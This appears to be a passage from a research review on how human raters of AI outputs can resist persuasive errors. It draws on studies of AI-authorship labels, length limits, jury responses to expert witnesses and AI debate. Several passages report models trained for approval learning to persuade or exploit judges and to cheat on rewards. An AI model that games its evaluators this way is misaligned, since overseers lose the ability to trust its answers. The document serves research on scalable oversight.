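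In the analysis of 30 experiments, financial incentives improved discrimination without making people stricter, while reminders to consider accuracy and feedback on answers did neither. This may be the inoculation literature's most useful finding for rating work, because a developer can pay evaluators for correct verdicts on planted outputs. But the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study earned such a bonus and still approved far more wrong answers after the model's training. Incentives may reduce carelessness, but they don't give evaluators more time to find evidence.

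### Labels that say an AI wrote it

Several laws and proposals require AI-generated content to carry a label, partly in the hope that readers will treat it more critically. Early research gave this idea some support. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they thought an AI, rather than a person, had written them. In another experiment, people who learned that advice came from an AI considered its source less competent but were just as willing to use it.

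In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) measured changes of opinion directly. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some read that a human policy expert had, and some saw no author label.

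The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average. About 92% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels barely changed the messages' effect. The AI label changed the effect by 0.1 points compared with no label (confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0) and by −1.0 points compared with the human label (−2.9 to 0.8). Labels did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it. Older people, however, responded less to the AI label than to the human one.

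The researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages, so the experiment tested labels only on fairly accurate text. The labels also described the AI as an expert, which may have offset some distrust. The data come from 2024, and opinions of AI have probably changed since. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that a plain AI label usefully protects most readers.

An AI label may sometimes make people less wary. Tormala and Lu found people more receptive to opposing messages when told that an AI had written them. Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* reports that people were also more willing to share such messages and look for more information, and less hostile to the other side. Tormala notes that the research did not consider whether the information was accurate. The greater openness would therefore help bad arguments as well as good ones.

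People object to AI persuasion when asked to imagine it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge descriptions of political outreach, varying whether a person or a chatbot would contact them and whether the purpose was to inform or to persuade. People judged chatbot outreach more negatively on five of the six measures in both countries. For example, they considered it less acceptable and a greater threat to their freedom to form their own opinions. They also judged openly persuasive outreach more harshly than informative outreach.

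These results are compatible because people can dislike the idea of an AI contacting them and still change their minds when they read what it wrote. This is a problem for human feedback, since evaluators' verdicts could reflect either their dislike of AI or how persuasive the text is. If a label makes evaluators score all AI answers lower but leaves them just as susceptible to convincing errors, the developer sees lower approval rates but learns nothing more about quality.

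In ordinary rating work, an AI label adds no information, because evaluators already know that an AI wrote every answer. The label appears on every output, good or bad, so by Bayes' rule it doesn't change the odds that an output is good.

Labels help evaluators judge quality only if they vary with the quality of the outputs. A note that a program passed its tests, or that nobody has checked an answer's citations, would meet this condition if the system attached it automatically. The model must not write the note itself, because evaluators would then have to trust its claim to have checked everything. Authorship labels may still be useful where people review human and AI work together, but hiding the author may be better, since knowing it could make evaluators stricter or more lenient toward one source regardless of the work's quality.

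### Limits on length and speed

Unlike the other defenses, limits on what the model can write change the answer rather than the evaluator's attitude. In the experiment described earlier, limiting AI to human length and speed removed its lead over coached debaters, but the AI still moved people by nearly 10 points.

Short answers help evaluators mainly because they are easier to check. Suppose an answer contains one false claim on which its conclusion depends, and the evaluator has time to check three claims chosen at random. The chance of finding the false one is 14% if the answer makes 22 claims, 25% if it makes 12, and 50% if it makes six. Shorter answers protect evaluators by giving them better evidence, not by making them more suspicious, so they need not reduce approval of good answers.

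The benefit is smaller when many claims are false, because three random checks will then probably find a false one whether the answer is long or short.

Short messages can also be very persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison told GPT-4.1 to keep its replies short, and in three rounds it shifted the views of people who had received no warning by 0.84 standard deviations. When Costello and colleagues told a model to be brief in the conspiracy dialogues, it was no less effective than the standard version. A model trained for approval under a word limit would probably learn which few claims convince evaluators best, so an experiment with models that had no such training may overstate how well a word limit protects evaluators.

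A length limit may also make the model leave out an important exception. A developer could reduce this risk by requiring every short answer to state its conclusion, the claims the conclusion depends on and its main uncertainty. The developer could also count a missing exception as an error in the planted outputs used to test evaluators.

Word limits would also lower approval of some good answers. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment with law school admission questions, explanations helped people accept the AI's right answers and correct its wrong ones, and a strict limit might have removed much of that benefit. Limits therefore suit answers made up of many separate facts, where each addition is one more thing to check, better than chains of reasoning, which are harder to follow when a step is missing.

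Speed limits matter only when evaluators talk with the model before scoring it. A delay gives them time to think of objections, but the experiment with debaters changed length and speed together, so it does not show how much the delay contributed. For evaluators who read a finished answer, the nearest equivalent is a required pause before they submit a verdict. A 30-second pause would lengthen a three-minute task by a sixth. A developer could test whether the pause helps by requiring it for a random half of the planted outputs.

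## What juries and expert witnesses show about judging persuasive experts

Courts have long asked ordinary people to approve or reject claims they cannot check. In lawsuits over the weed killer Roundup, scientists have given conflicting testimony about whether it caused a plaintiff's cancer, and a jury without training in the subject had to choose between them. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025), a review of the research, cites the judge Learned Hand, who observed in 1901 that jurors need an expert because they lack the expert's knowledge, and that for the same reason they are poorly equipped to choose between two experts who disagree.

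An evaluator who reads an AI system's answer on an unfamiliar subject is in much the same position as a juror hearing an expert witness. Saks (2023) notes a long-standing fear that jurors give experts too much weight. In 1858 the US Supreme Court observed, in a remark reprinted in *Trials & tribulations*, that opposite expert opinions "may be obtained in any amount".

### The safeguards

American federal courts screen experts before the jury hears them. From the 1920s, many judges admitted scientific evidence if the relevant scientists generally accepted it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court made judges responsible for deciding whether the evidence was relevant and reliable. *Making Science Clear in Court*, an Association for Psychological Science essay by the psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera, lists the Court's criteria: whether the theory is falsifiable,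 whether other scientists have reviewed the research, how often the method is wrong, and whether the field accepts it.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains the requirements for expert testimony. Since an amendment of December 2023, it has explicitly required the side offering an expert to show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets them. The expert's opinion must also reflect a reliable application of the method to the facts, which is meant to stop experts from claiming more than their method supports. The drafters thought too many judges had been leaving these questions to juries.

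The equivalent for AI outputs is an automatic check before an evaluator sees the answer. Suppose half of all outputs are good, and the check removes half of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. If evaluators approve 80% of the good outputs they see and 30% of the bad ones, the check would raise the share of approved outputs that are good from 73% to 84%. The gain would be smaller if the bad outputs that pass the check were the most convincing ones.

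In *Daubert*, the Court relied on three more safeguards to limit the harm from bad science that a judge lets through. The other side can cross-examine the expert and call its own, and the judge instructs the jury on how much proof the law requires. Psychologists have tested most of these safeguards with mock juries, in which volunteers read, hear or watch a trial and give a verdict. Researchers can write the testimony themselves, so they know which expert has the better evidence.

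### Credentials and clear explanations

In *Complex Scientific Testimony* (1996), Cooper, Bennett and Sukel showed 54 adults a one-hour video of a trial about whether industrial chemicals called PCBs had caused a worker's cancer. The plaintiff's expert had either degrees and a post from prestigious universities or more modest credentials. He gave the same evidence either in plain words or in jargon, such as "hepatomegaly" for liver damage. The defense expert always had impressive credentials and used complex language.

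Cooper and colleagues found that when the plaintiff's expert used jargon, 91% of jurors sided with him if his credentials were impressive and 64% if they were modest. When he spoke plainly, 64% sided with him if his credentials were impressive and 83% if they were modest, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers conclude that jurors rely on credentials when they cannot follow the content, which fits the theory that people use such cues when they cannot weigh an argument.

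The experiment was small, and one of its statistics looks wrong. With 12 and 16 people in the two jargon groups, the verdicts must have been 11 of 12 and 10 of 16. The article gives a probability of 0.001 that chance would produce such a gap, but the same test on those numbers gives about 0.18. The jurors' probability estimates support the conclusion better. Those who heard jargon put the chance that PCBs had caused the cancer at 96% if the expert had impressive credentials and 49% if he did not.

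Newer and larger experiments found that credentials mattered less. In *The Message or the Messenger* (Gittings, Giffin and Salerno, 2025), 1,853 people across three studies read an expert's testimony about touch DNA, the traces people leave on things they handle. An expert with a doctorate seemed more knowledgeable than one with a bachelor's degree, but the degree did not consistently affect verdicts. How satisfying jurors found the explanation did predict verdicts. This result is partly correlational, so people who already thought the defendant guilty may have liked an explanation that pointed to guilt.

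In the third study, Gittings and colleagues randomly varied how clearly the expert explained the same evidence. Jurors thought the clearer expert knew more about the field in general, but the wording had no direct effect on verdicts. The two sets of experiments are compatible if credentials matter mainly when the explanation fails, since jurors found even the muddled DNA testimony fairly satisfying.

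An evaluator who compares two answers from the same model cannot use credentials to choose between them, so wording can influence the choice more. The DNA result suggests a further risk that a clearly written answer will make the evaluator think the model knows the subject, and so accept its next answer more readily.

### Who notices flawed research

Kovera and her colleagues tested whether judges, lawyers and jurors notice bad research. They described a psychologist who planned to testify about her own study in a sexual harassment case. In some versions, the study had no control group, or a second factor could have explained the result. Judges were as willing to admit the flawed study as the sound one, and jurors missed the same flaws. Among lawyers, 95% said they would try to have the testimony excluded, whichever version they had read, and they questioned the design of the sound study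 as often as that of the flawed ones.

When a well-informed lawyer pointed out during cross-examination that a study had no control group, jurors took this into account. Cross-examination did not make them better at recognizing a study that measured the wrong thing or a psychological test that gave inconsistent results.

*Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) tested cross-examination with 192 students in 32 juries. Each jury heard two experts disagree about PCBs and cancer, one relying on a sound study and the other on a flawed one. Lawyers attacked both experts' credentials and fees in front of every jury, and in front of half of them a lawyer also exposed the flaws in the weaker study.

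After deliberating, jurors who had heard about the flaws rated the stronger expert's credibility 5.1 on a six-point scale and the weaker one's 3.5. Jurors who had heard only the personal attacks gave 4.8 and 4.4. Exposing the flaws therefore helped jurors tell the experts apart and did not just make them distrust both. Deliberation also made jurors more accurate if they knew about the flaws, but among those who did not, the students least inclined to think things through became slightly less accurate.

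The experiment assumed that lawyers attack only research that deserves it, so the stronger expert never faced unfair criticism of his methods. The lawyers in Kovera's study, however, were ready to criticize sound and flawed research alike. An AI critic that helps evaluators would need to be tested on both good and bad answers, because it adds nothing if it finds equally convincing faults in both.

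### More discerning or only more skeptical

An opposing expert should be the strongest safeguard, because someone with equal knowledge can explain what is wrong with the testimony. In a 2008 experiment by Levett and Kovera, jurors read a trial transcript in which the defense expert relied on either sound or flawed research. Some read only that expert's testimony, while others also read testimony from a prosecution expert, who either criticized the defense expert's methods or did not.

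Jurors who read testimony from an opposing expert gave more guilty verdicts, whether the defense expert's research was sound or flawed and whether or not the opposing expert discussed its methods. As Hans notes, jurors could partly distinguish sound research from flawed research, but the opposing expert did not make them better at it. This is a threshold shift like the one many warnings produce. Levett (2005) found the same general distrust in her dissertation studies, *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*.

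Experts who testify about the reliability of eyewitnesses usually have this effect too. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* cites a review of 12 early studies, in which such testimony made jurors more skeptical of eyewitnesses in 10. Eight of the studies could also test whether jurors got better at telling reliable witnesses from unreliable ones, and jurors improved in only two.

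Some opposing experts change verdicts. In research that Hans describes, a defense expert neutralized the prosecution's fingerprint evidence by saying that the print was too poor to judge or that it excluded the defendant. An expert who only discussed error rates in fingerprinting had less effect. In a mock trial with 155 jurors, a defense expert persuaded jurors to discount invalid testimony about matching hairs, while the judge's instructions did not affect verdicts. But the mock trial did not test sound hair evidence, so general distrust could explain the result.

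The clearest improvement came when an opposing expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors each flaw and why it undermined the conclusion. Salerno and colleagues' successful cross-examination was similarly specific. A rebuttal to an AI answer is therefore more likely to help evaluators if it identifies the faulty step and explains how the conclusion depends on it. A general statement that experts disagree may only lower approval.

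### How real juries do

Real juries seem to perform better than the experiments suggest. In 50 civil trials in Arizona, where jurors may question witnesses, jurors asked experts 257 questions. Only 5.8% were about credentials or experience, while a third were about causation. Recordings of their deliberations show that jurors argued about the content of the testimony, and that those who understood it best had the most influence.

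In a classic study, judges recorded how they would have decided cases tried by juries, and agreed with the jury 78% of the time in both criminal and civil trials. Later research found no more disagreement in complex cases than in simple ones. If a judge and a jury were equally accurate and erred independently, 78% agreement would mean that each was right about 87% of the time. But judges also struggle with science, so the same persuasive expert could mislead both into agreeing on a wrong verdict. The agreement shows that juries are not hopelessly confused, but not how often a skilled expert deceives them.

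### How a novice can choose between experts

Philosophers have asked whether a layperson can have good reasons for believing one expert over another. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes two approaches. The layperson can try to settle the disputed question directly, which is unpromising because the experts know far more, or can judge how reliable each expert is.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, takes the second approach and proposes five kinds of evidence:

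- the arguments that the experts give, including how well each answers the other
- how many other experts agree with each side
- what people who assess experts think of them, as shown by degrees and prizes, for instance
- signs of interests or bias
- their track records

Goldman does not expect a novice to follow the arguments in full. Someone who cannot judge a technical claim may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other avoids them. But a skilled debater can give the same impression without being right, so this evidence is weak if experts differ in persuasive skill. AI systems can be fluent on any subject, which weakens this evidence further.

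Track records are more useful because some expert claims can eventually be checked. A novice cannot predict an eclipse, but anyone can see whether one happens on the predicted day. The planted errors described earlier give a developer this kind of evidence about a model, although a good record on questions that can be checked may not carry over to the rest.

By Bayes' rule, a second expert's agreement adds evidence for a claim only if, given what the first expert said, the second is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose each expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Two independent endorsements turn even odds into 16 to 1 in favor of the claim, but if the second expert only repeats the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1.

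Goldman concludes that the agreement of a leader's followers adds nothing to the leader's opinion. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this is not true in general, though he accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea. Followers' agreement could add something if, for example, they had some skill in choosing whom to follow. Ten copies of one AI model have made no such choice, so their agreement adds little.

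The legal scholar Scott Brewer was more pessimistic, arguing in 1998 that non-experts cannot reliably use credentials, demeanor or their own grasp of the argument to choose between scientists, so their choices are often arbitrary even when they are right. He thought justice required better, and proposed that whoever has legal authority to decide should also understand the science. For AI developers, that would mean hiring experts as evaluators, which doesn't help with questions that no available expert can answer.

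### Two AI systems arguing before a weaker judge

AI debate uses the courtroom's method. Two models argue for different answers, and a less knowledgeable person or model decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A single adviser's persuasive skill helps whatever answer it defends, but the skills of two equally persuasive debaters largely cancel out, so which answer is true may determine who wins.

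The best-known success is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues. Two models read a story and argued over the answer to a question about it, before a judge who could not see the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one, and weaker AI judges were right 76% and 48% of the time. When the researchers selected more persuasive arguments for both sides, the judges became more accurate. The setup favored the truth, because the debaters could quote the story and the judges could see which quotations were genuine.

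*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested AI debate on a topic where people already had strong opinions. Sixty-eight judges with mainstream or skeptical views on COVID-19 decided whether claims about the disease were true. They questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o adviser, which argued for the right answer about half the time.

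In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used little-known scientific topics and Claude Opus 4.5. They chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. The debaters had no hidden text to quote from. The table shows how often people chose the right answer before and after.

| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
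|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views on COVID-19 (Rahman and colleagues) | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Skeptical views on COVID-19 (Rahman and colleagues) | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |
| Non-experts on little-known science (Carro and colleagues) | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |

In Rahman and colleagues' data, judges who had talked with a single adviser were much more willing to agree with it but hardly any better at telling right advice from wrong. Before the conversation, they already held the view the adviser would defend in 62% of cases when it was right and 39% when it was wrong. Afterward, they agreed with 84% of right advice and 63% of wrong advice. If half of the advice were right, only 57% of the advice they accepted would be right.

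The judges' confidence was misleading too. A Brier score measures the error in stated probabilities, so lower is better, and always answering "50%" would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after talking to one adviser.

These successes have limits. Debate's lead over the single adviser among skeptical judges could be chance. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, about 90 people saw debates, so their final accuracy of 58% has a margin of error of about 10 points and could be no better than guessing. The debates clearly corrected some false beliefs but did not make these judges reliable. Those who were at least 85% confident afterward were right 75% of the time, but they made up only about a quarter of the pooled sample.

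Other experiments found no reliable benefit from debate. Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work notes that, in 2022 research, short debates did not help people answer difficult reading questions. When debaters had no information that the judge lacked, AI judges did not consistently do better with a debate than by answering alone. Work from 2026 found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at recognizing right answers.

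Weaker AI judges are not a safe substitute for people. In Carro and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after debates, while that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. When three copies of one model discussed a debate, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, and the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. Human groups did best when they voted and gave confident judges more weight, and discussion brought no further improvement.

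Developers have begun training models through debate. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which this improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. They also cite a study in which debate led to less cheating on the reward than training on an AI grader's verdicts. Debate can therefore improve the training signal, but debaters still have an incentive to persuade the judge.

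Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, propose testing whether a judge responds to strong arguments without letting the better advocate decide the case. They gave AI judges 15 appeal cases on which real judges had disagreed, and varied the quality of the advocate on each side. A developer could do the same with human evaluators on questions with known answers, by randomly giving the better debater the right or the wrong side. If the evaluators' accuracy depends heavily on which side the better debater gets, they are judging the debaters' skill more than the answers.

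### Where the courtroom comparison breaks down

Expert witnesses learn slowly from juries. Someone who testified ten times a year for 30 years would see 300 verdicts, each of which also depended on the rest of the trial. By contrast, Liang and colleagues trained their small AI shopping adviser on 10,000 comparisons. Lawyers also select for persuasiveness by hiring experts who come across well, but a witness cannot adjust after every sentence that a jury liked.

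Expert witnesses also have human limits. An expert can make only so many claims in an hour, and the other side can usually find someone of similar ability who has read the same research. Perhaps only another model could keep up with a very capable one, but copies of the same model may share errors. Courts reduce this problem by letting each side choose its own expert.

Experts also testify under oath and can be prosecuted for perjury if they knowingly lie. Such prosecutions are rare because it is hard to prove that someone did not believe their own opinion. But a lie can also end a career, and lawyers can confront experts with what they said in earlier trials.

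A model has no career to lose, though a developer can penalize false claims during training. If auditors check 5% of answers and catch every false claim in them, the penalty has to be more than 20 times the reward for a false claim to deter them. If they catch only half, it has to be more than 40 times. Training would still favor the false claims that auditors miss. The threat of perjury deters deliberate lies but not mistakes.

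Trials are also slow. A jury may spend days on one case, while an evaluator may have three minutes for an answer. Rahman and colleagues' debate sessions took about 11 minutes each, so a developer could collect nearly four ordinary ratings in the time of one debate. Debate is therefore most worth the extra time for answers that evaluators cannot check alone.

Courts seldom learn whether a verdict was right, but developers can test each safeguard on planted outputs whose quality they already know and drop any that only makes people more suspicious.
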